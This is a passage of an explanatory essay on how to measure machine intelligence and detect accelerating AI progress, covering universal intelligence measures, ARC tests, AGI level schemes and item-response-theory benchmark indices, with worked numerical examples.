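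Legg and Veness also reduce the error in AIQ comparisons by running both agents on the same sample of programs, so that neither gets an easier set. The variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is large if both agents find the same programs easy. For example, if each score has a standard error of 5, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 7. If using the same sample gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.2. Anyone tracking gains between successive versions of a system could use this method with any set of tasks.

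Ranking six simple algorithms in the expected order is a fairly weak check on the test. Legg and Veness say that experiments can confirm only that the theory behaves as expected when suitably approximated, not that an intelligence test is correct.

### A test for people and machines

Testing people as well as machines is a harder check on a measure. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime test" for humans, animals and machines. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains how it differs from Legg and Hutter's measure. The tester starts with very simple environments, chosen because they separate good subjects from bad ones, and makes them more complex and faster as the subject succeeds. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate result. The score depends on how far the subject gets in complexity and speed,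 not on its average reward over all environments.

An adaptive test is attractive for detecting a takeoff because a better system can always move on to something harder, whereas in the toy example even a perfect chess player gains only 1/1,024 from chess. The adaptive test also gives credit for speed.

Javier Insa Cabrera and colleagues built a first prototype of a universal intelligence test and gave it to people and to a Q-learning program. In his master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) wrote that for the test to succeed, the difference between the two sets of scores should match the real difference in intelligence. The environments had three, six or nine states with random links between them, and the good and bad states changed along a fixed random path. People and the program did the same exercises through different interfaces.

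The people did no better than the program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They suggest this may be because it did not adapt to the subject as the full anytime test would, its patterns were simple, and it had no noise or other agents. Legg and Veness suspect that patterns with a simple random structure suit algorithms better than people.

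Another explanation is that the test was accurate. Four years earlier, Legg and Hutter had wondered whether humans have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because a large part of the brain specialises in handling input from the human senses. The experiment does not rule this out. But it is hard to accept that a few lines of code and a table of numbers are about as intelligent as a person, who could learn to write that code, and most people would reject the test instead.

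But if we reject a score because it conflicts with what we already believe about people, we are using those beliefs to validate the test, and the formula was supposed to make that unnecessary. Psychologists can defend IQ tests partly because the scores predict school results. No one has shown that scores in small random environments predict anything comparable for machines. The prototype's failure shows that tasks derived from a very general definition do not necessarily measure the ability people have in mind. It does not refute the full anytime test, which might have separated people from the program at higher levels.

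### Which computer should set the tasks?

Every value of K depends on the reference machine. If the machine's basic operations manipulate lists, environments built from lists have short programs and therefore a large weight. Logic puzzles get more weight on a machine designed for logical rules. Legg and Hutter point to a theorem that limits this dependence. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so changing machines can increase K by no more than that length.

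But changing K by a fixed number of bits changes the weight by a fixed factor, which can be large. With a ten-bit translator, a weight can fall to 1/1,024 of its former value. Suppose that on a second machine chess takes two bits, finding the right button takes four, and alternating takes ten. The agents in the table behave as before, but the chess program now scores 0.282 and the learner 0.057.

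Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as we like. For the do-nothing agent, the proof uses an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Some reference machines give this environment nearly all the weight. On those machines, any agent that tries something else loses nearly all its reward, so the do-nothing agent scores close to the maximum.

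Making a good agent score badly is just as easy. Suppose an environment never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always gives full reward otherwise. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to this environment will give AIXI a score near zero and many foolish agents a score near one. Leike and Hutter state this result for AIXI, but their proof uses only its first action, so the same method works against any agent whose first action is predictable.

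The paper calls the measure "entirely subjective", a considerable concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI and co-invented the measure. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes the weights in the definition, so an agent's intelligence is defined only relative to a given set of weights. Symmetric weights can guarantee that a random agent scores one half, but the distances between other scores still depend on the machine.

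The most natural reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Veness say that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, and that varying the number of symbols and the order of the outputs did not change the results much. This is somewhat reassuring, but these were small changes to one machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but a general rule to exclude them is hard to find. One attempt looked for the machines that other machines can simulate most easily, and it failed because the calculation has no stable answer. We could require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. But we would then have to choose the standard machine, and a rigged machine may need only about ten extra bits to simulate an ordinary one.

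Legg and Hutter also suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. An agent that had fallen into the trap during practice could avoid it in the test, so practice would protect very capable learners. It would help limited agents much less, and these include every system built so far.

A different reply is to give up neutrality and choose a machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Legg and Veness think this would suit practical purposes better but would be far harder to build. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard gives a good reason to want such a machine. He points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth than AIXI would, and he would advise against riding in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. Much of the usefulness of present AI models comes from this kind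 of knowledge, and a measure over all computable worlds gives very little credit for it.

### Ranking agents by the opponents they beat

Hibbard had already proposed another measure in 2011. In Legg and Hutter's sum, easy environments count for more than hard ones. Hibbard arranges environments in a hierarchy of increasingly difficult sets, and an agent's intelligence is the number of the hardest set it can pass.

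One version uses a guessing game. On each turn, a predictor guesses which bit its opponent will produce, and the opponent tries to produce the other one. The predictor wins if all its guesses are right from some turn onwards. An opponent with enough computing time can work out what the predictor will guess and do the opposite, so a longer time limit makes opponents harder to beat. The predictor's score is the highest level of the time limit at which it beats every opponent that stays within it.

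Samuel Alexander and Hibbard later separated the general idea, judging a predictor by how fast the running times of its defeated opponents grow, from Hibbard's particular way of grading that growth. They then tried other ways of grading it, including the big-O notation that computer scientists use to classify algorithms by speed. Some of these classify predictors instead of giving each a single number.

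Their phrase "growth rate" could mislead anyone looking for a takeoff, because it describes how fast an opponent's running time increases from one turn of the game to the next, not how fast anyone is improving the predictor. Suppose one opponent needs n² steps to produce its nth bit and another needs 2ⁿ. At the tenth bit they need 100 and 1,024 steps, and at the twentieth 400 and 1,048,576. The second opponent's running time has the higher growth rate, and a predictor that beats all opponents of that kind gets a higher score. A predictor that had not changed in ten years could therefore have a very high "growth rate".

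Repeated tests with Hibbard's measure would show when an AI reached a new level. But the spacing of the levels depends on the chosen list of time limits, so the scale is only ordinal and cannot give an acceleration factor.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either a score. He treats each environment as a voter that supports whichever agent earns more reward in it. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with a finite number of voters, a voting rule can meet a few reasonable conditions only if one voter decides everything. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet the conditions without such a voter, but the proof is non-constructive, so nobody can write down an example and use it to compare two real systems.

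Alexander also explains why intelligence should not be judged by performance in a single environment. For any deterministic agent in an environment without randomness, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by replaying a fixed list of actions and ignoring everything it observes. The same applies to any fixed test with known answers. François Chollet raises a related objection to defining intelligence by skill: developers can increase a system's skill by adding prior knowledge and training data.

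### From a universal score to a rate of progress

Suppose we test one system in the toy environments three times, a year apart. In the first test, it scores 0.5 in each button game and 0 in chess. In the second, it scores 0.9 at finding the right button. In the third, it also scores 0.9 at alternating and wins at chess.

| Reference machine | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Acceleration factor |
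|---|---|---|---|
| First (chess takes 10 bits) | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| Second (chess takes 2 bits) | 0.025 | 0.250 | 10 |

On the first machine, progress has slowed to about a quarter of its earlier pace, and on the second it is ten times as fast. A measure therefore can't give definite evidence of a takeoff unless it specifies the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's rigged machines refute the claim that universal intelligence is an objective quantity, but a monitor can still track one AIQ score over time by publishing a simple reference machine in advance and keeping to it.

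The bigger difficulty is interpreting that score. The ability that matters most in a takeoff is probably AI research. A program describing a research laboratory as an environment, with its computers, data and scientific literature, would be enormous, so the laboratory would have practically zero weight in the sum. An AI could go from useless to superhuman at research with almost no direct effect on its score. The score would rise only if the same advance also made the AI better in much simpler environments, which might happen, but no one has established that it would. Making the random programs longer would not solve this, because tasks can be hard without resembling any work that people want done. Legg and Veness found that many environments of about 30 symbols were already incomprehensible to them.

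Running these tests can also take too much computation. Legg and Veness ran 10,000 samples in most of their tests, with episodes of up to 100,000 turns, so a single score could require up to a billion actions. That is feasible for an agent that consists of a table of numbers, but it would take an enormous amount of computation for a large language model that has to generate text before each action. They used fewer samples for MC-AIXI for this reason. Shorter episodes would need less computation, but they can change the ranking.

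A universal measure would make more sense as a secondary check than as the main alarm. If a system's AIQ rose sharply on a fixed machine, its developers would have reason to ask whether its general ability to learn had improved. Testing on fresh random programs would rule out memorised answers but not practice, because a developer could train a model on millions of other programs from the same generator.

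## Measures based on human abilities and on speed of learning

Another approach is to call a machine generally intelligent when it can do, or learn to do, what people can. Legg and Hutter deliberately left people out of their definition, but Legg also co-wrote two Google DeepMind proposals that take this approach.

### Tests that a machine passes or fails

The best-known test of this kind is the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Nils Nilsson's employment test, from *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), requires a machine to do the jobs people ordinarily do. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot enters an average American house and has to find the coffee, work out the coffee machine's buttons and make a cup.

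Passing a single test doesn't show how fast the machine was improving. We also can't calculate a rate from the dates when machines pass several such tests, because nobody knows how much more intelligence the coffee test requires than the imitation game.

We could score the imitation game by the share of judges who choose wrongly, but even a perfect imitator would score only a half, and being better than people would not raise a machine's score. Turing saw that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, or its accuracy would give it away. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) add in *Position* that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that modern language models already pass some versions of it.

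Nilsson's proposed test is more useful here because it measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. But suppose every job consists of 20 duties, and machines master one more duty of each job every month. The fraction would stay at zero for 19 months and rise to 100% in the twentieth, so steady progress would look like a rapid increase.

### Whether abilities work only in combination

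Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suspects that general intelligence behaves rather like this. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with eight of them would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might be able to do hardly anything, an effect they call cognitive synergy.

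Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger supposition, which they call tricky cognitive synergy: for any given task, somebody can build a simple specialised program that does better than six of the ten components. This is plausible if components that have to cooperate are harder to build than components that work alone. If it is true, specialised programs will do best on every test of intermediate progress, and people who are well on the way to AGI will have no results that show it. Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have proved nothing. The conclusion also suited them, since they were building such a system and had to persuade sceptics and funders, though they say they would love to have a good intermediate test.

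Later systems count against the strict version of the argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of zero in four of ten ability domains, yet people found many uses for it. GPT-5 improved in three of those four and in several others. The models improved gradually, and each was useful while still incomplete. This doesn't fully refute the argument, because Goertzel's components are parts of a mechanism, whereas the domains are kinds of performance. GPT-5 also still couldn't store new long-term memories, an ability that might transform the others. Morris and colleagues suggest that the ability to learn new skills may particularly accelerate progress.

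A weaker version of the argument seems right to me in outline only if we state it as arithmetic.

Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and an AI system succeeds at each with probability q, independently of the others. It then does the job with probability q¹⁰. If q rises by 0.1 a year from 0.5, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and finally 100%. A test that averages the abilities shows constant progress over those five years, while a test of whole jobs shows a sharp acceleration. Foreseeing the effects of AI requires results for whole jobs, but testing the abilities separately gives earlier warning.

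In the discussion below the essay, Russell Wallace suggested a test made up of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that the highest-scoring system would depend on how the tasks were weighted.

### Levels instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with their Levels of AGI scheme. They rate a system by its depth (how well it performs compared with people who have the relevant skill) and its breadth (narrow or general). The last column of the table is an addition to their scheme, based on the assumption that ability follows a normal curve among skilled adults.

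| Level | Minimum performance | Standard deviations above the median skilled adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | – |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 0 |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | 1.3 |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2.3 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | About 6, if a billion people have the skill |

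"Levels of AGI" assigns a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The program Stockfish is superhuman, but only at chess, so it is classed as narrow. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they wrote competent short essays and simple code but did worse at most other tasks.

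The levels are only an ordinal scale. Under the table's assumption, a system improving at a constant pace would take about three and a half times as long to get from Exceptional to Superhuman as from Expert to Exceptional. Someone who judged the pace by how quickly the system reached each new level would conclude that progress had slowed dramatically.

Breadth is even harder to grade. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for giving generality only two values, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose a scale with several levels, one of which requires a system to operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive task domains. A textbook chapter, *Intelligence*, favours percentages for both dimensions, so that a system might outperform 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks. The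 percentage of tasks is hard to establish because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, and the result depends on whether translation counts as one task or as a thousand language pairs.

Morris and colleagues leave these questions open. They propose no benchmark, decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass, and want testers to keep adding new tasks. New tasks are a good way to find gaps in an AGI candidate, but they make scores over time impossible to compare unless older models take them too.

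### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

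| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
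| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Each domain consists of smaller parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 missed two of the induction points and the point for adapting.

A third of the total gain came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Connecting GPT-4 to separate image and speech models might have added some of those points without improving its reasoning.

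The weights also affect how much progress there seems to be. If we leave out sight and hearing and rescale the other eight domains to total 100, GPT-4 scores 34 and GPT-5 scores 59, so the gain falls from 30 points to 25. If we multiply the domain scores instead of adding them, both models score zero, which shows no progress. Multiplying has some justification, because Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They call equal weights one of many reasonable choices and recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the theory determines the list of domains, but testers must still decide the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests.

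Two total scores give an average rate of about 12 points a year between the two models' release dates, but they can't show whether that rate changed. A longer series of scores would need consistent grading. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and expect people to use the best tests available and reach their own estimates. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular questions. But if two graders differ by six points, switching from the stricter one to the more lenient one would look like half a year of progress.

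### What happens above the human level

GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics. A later model could prove theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century and still score 10. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, since they want to measure human-level AI and not superintelligence. But the score can therefore fail to reflect the most important part of a takeoff. A model might gain only a few points by becoming a superhuman researcher, but would gain ten by acquiring an ordinary memory.

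*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's cognitive framework for comparing AI systems with people. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same broad set of unpublished tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms.

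The framework has not yet produced a measured profile of an AI system. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public hackathon to build the missing tests.

The result depends on which people the AI is compared with. If only 2% of adults can program, any AI that programs at all outperforms 98% of a representative sample, but it may be worse than most of the skilled programmers Morris and colleagues would compare it with. Letting the AI use tools also affects the result. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, and give the human participants the same tools, though they concede that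 a search engine can ruin a test of memory.

Percentiles also misrepresent the pace of progress. In this invented example, an AI's ability starts at the human median and its yearly gain doubles every year.

| Year | Ability, in standard deviations above the median | Gain | Percentile | Gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69.1 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 93.3 | 24.2 |
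| 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 99.98 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4 | 100 | 0.02 |

The percentile rises slightly faster in the second year and then almost stops, just as the AI's ability begins to grow rapidly. The percentile therefore cannot measure growth far beyond the human level, and it becomes insensitive well before the AI matches the best human. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

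In theory, standard deviations have no such limit. But to use them above the human range, testers need tasks that nobody in the sample can do and whose answers can still be checked. The human sample then provides only the scale's starting point and unit, and the rest of the measurement depends on the tasks.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a measure with no human ceiling. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Chollet treats skill as the product of intelligence, so he distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it creates. For example, a method for training networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one of the games is a skill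 program. The system creates the program during a training phase, and the program then has to handle new situations in an evaluation phase.

In simplified form, Chollet's formula averages the following quantity over the tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 10 units of experience and scores 0.02, while the second needs 90 and scores 0.004. By this measure, the first is five times as intelligent on this task because it learns faster. Chollet defines the quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's sum for the same reason.

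Chollet rejects their aim of a universal scale because he thinks intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, and the human range is the only one we can assess meaningfully at present. But he sees no reason to suppose that human efficiency is the maximum. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence is only efficient learning. One practical reason to share this doubt is that a developer with enough chips and data could produce superb AI researchers through very inefficient learning. A takeoff could then begin without any rise in learning efficiency, the quantity Chollet proposes to measure.

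### From the formula to the ARC tests

Chollet wanted to compare people and machines on tasks that assume only what people know from birth. He took a list of this knowledge from the psychological theory of Core Knowledge: objects and simple physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He excluded language, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what they mean.

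Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the second grid.

Each task gives only a few examples, so experience within the task is small and equal for all solvers, but the test does not control for what a solver learned earlier. For a language model, that earlier learning includes a large part of the internet, so the denominator of the formula is unknown. The usual score is also the percentage of tasks solved, which does not measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy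 differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. As the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. That is closer to Chollet's definition, although it counts only the experience a system gains during the game. These are some of the scores that the foundation has recorded:

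| Test | Release | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024); 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% (best at release) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025); 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

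The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the score for Astra, and also reports 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's context management. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for language models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than one, and ARC-AGI-3 for a few months.

This does not establish an acceleration, because the tests differ in difficulty and developers paid far more attention to the later ones. Even within ARC-AGI-3, whether progress accelerated depends on the scale, because scores on almost any test rise fastest in the middle of the range. The score rose by about 30 points in the first four months and by another 32 in the next six weeks, an acceleration factor of about 3.2. If we convert the scores into odds, as for chess ratings, the odds doubled about every 19 days in the first period and every 21 days in the second, a slight slowdown.

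### Better learners or better preparation?

These scores may mean that the models became much better at learning. The foundation keeps the scored tasks private, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them. The move from grids to games was also a large change, yet models went from scoring almost nothing to more than half marks within six months.

The other reading is that developers prepared their models for the format. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and they think other frontier models probably had similar exposure. They tested whether five models could use a rule in ways other than the usual one. Each model had to write a program for the rule, recognise pairs of grids that follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input.

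On the public training tasks, the models produced the correct grid in 63% to 89% of cases but passed all five other tests in only 21% to 58%. On 50 new tasks that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five in 1% to 8% of cases. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 public tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 both times. So a model's total can stay about the same between runs even when its grasp of the individual rules is rather unstable.

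Some of the drop is expected because a model must pass five tests instead of one. A model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. For the new tasks, the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the correct grid, which doesn't show how often people would pass all five tests. The results are good evidence that models understand the rule less well than a correct grid suggests, but weaker evidence that they learn worse than people.

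Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% on ARC-AGI-1, while its preview version scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap is more striking, but preparation may not be the only explanation for it. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and planning, and they penalise wasted actions. In addition, people design a new ARC test because models have mastered the old one, and they look for tasks that current models fail, so a low score at release is almost guaranteed, however much the models have improved.

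Both readings are probably partly right, but we cannot tell from the published scores to what extent each is. A fairer test would use several unfamiliar formats that their designers had not checked against current models. Testers could keep the formats sealed, open one each year, and give it to old and new models on the same day. If newer models did better only on formats that developers had already seen, the likely reason would be preparation. If they also did better on a format that developers had not seen, they would have become better at handling something new.

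## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The three ARC tests differ too much in difficulty to form a single series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, finds that most other benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. We need a longer series than that to see whether progress has sped up, so we have to join many short ones together.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

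FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. Epoch AI launched this set of research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI later corrected faulty problems and released a second version with 43 problems, the version used in the table.

| Model | Release | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 20% |
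| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% |

The two scores from 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, which by mid-November 2026 also listed a best score of 100%. The next two come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last is OpenAI's own figure, from its *GPT-6 Astra*.

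The benchmark cannot separate weak models before this period or strong models after it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

Even in the year in between, it is unclear whether progress sped up or slowed down. The score rose by 13 points in the seven weeks from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 and by only 10 points in the twelve weeks from Fable 5 to Astra, which looks like a slowdown. But the odds of solving a problem doubled about every 36 days in the first period and every 31 days in the second, which suggests a slight speedup. With 43 problems in the set, one more failure would roughly halve Astra's odds and turn that speedup into a slowdown.

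### Comparing people who sat different exams

School examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Suppose Anna scores 70% on one mathematics exam and Ben scores 70% on another. We can't tell from these scores alone who is better. But if other students took both exams and averaged 80% on Anna's and 50% on Ben's, then Ben's exam was harder, and he is probably the better mathematician.

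We can also estimate by how much. The students who took both exams had odds of success of 4 to 1 on Anna's and 1 to 1 on Ben's, so the odds were four times as high on Anna's. Ben's odds on his own exam were 7 to 3, so on Anna's they should be about 28 to 3, or a score of roughly 90%.

Item response theory assigns each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and models the chance of a right answer as a function of the difference between them. According to *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed it "to distinguish true ability from test difficulty".

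### The formula and a worked example

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, apply the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores shoot up over a narrow range of capability.

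The formula also implies that the logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D). A one-unit gain in capability therefore multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by e^α, whatever the model's starting capability.

Suppose the best model gains one unit of capability every year. It is tested on three benchmarks with difficulties of 0, 3 and 6, each with a slope of 1.

| Year | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Middle benchmark (D = 3) | Hard benchmark (D = 6) |
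|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 50.0% |

Progress is perfectly steady, but someone who followed only the easy benchmark would think it had almost stopped. On the hard benchmark, the yearly gain grows from half a point to 23 points, which someone who followed only that benchmark might well mistake for a takeoff.

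The easy benchmark's score rises 23.1 points in the first year but only 1.1 points from year 4 to year 5, although capability rises by one unit each time. The later gain is hard to distinguish from luck. If the benchmark has 500 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3 points in the middle of the scale and 0.7 points near the ceiling. The first-year gain is therefore nearly eight times its standard error, while the later gain is less than twice its own.

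In practice we know the scores and have to work out the capabilities from them. Suppose the year-0 model took the easy and middle benchmarks, the year-3 model took the middle and hard ones, and the year-6 model took only the hard one. The year-0 model's log odds are 0 on the easy benchmark and −3 on the middle one, so the middle one is three units harder. Likewise, we can tell from the year-3 model's results that the hard benchmark is three units harder than the middle one. The year-6 model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so it must be six units above the year-0 model, even though the two models took no benchmark in common.

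Errors also pass along such a chain. If we place the hard benchmark half a unit too high, every model we place using it will also be half a unit too high, and progress will seem to speed up where the two benchmarks join.

Real benchmarks also differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 points of extra capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same gain takes about 13 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, WeirdML would be informative for two and a half years and ARC-AGI for eleven months.

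### Fitting the scale to real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete set would have 6,802, so about four-fifths were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which run all models the same way. Others came from outside sources, which often used different software around different models. The researchers dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method needs models that overlap on several benchmarks.

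The fitting procedure estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from these data, or 255 numbers in total. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts all the scores. It then adjusts the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit uses no release dates or information about computing power, so any trend over time in the results comes from the scores.

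The zero and the unit of the scale have to be chosen, because they can't be determined from the scores. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, C − D stays the same. If we double them all and halve the slopes, α(C − D) stays the same. Neither change affects the predictions. Ho and colleagues fix both the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for WinoGrande, an old benchmark in which a model works out which of two words fits a sentence. For the index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An acceleration factor is the same on either scale.

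A new, very hard benchmark is difficult to place on the scale. If a model with a capability of 2 scores 1%, then α(C − D) is about −4.6. The difficulty D could be 6.6 with a slope α of 1, or 3 with a slope of 4.6. The researchers can't tell which is right until models score higher, and they think that for now their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

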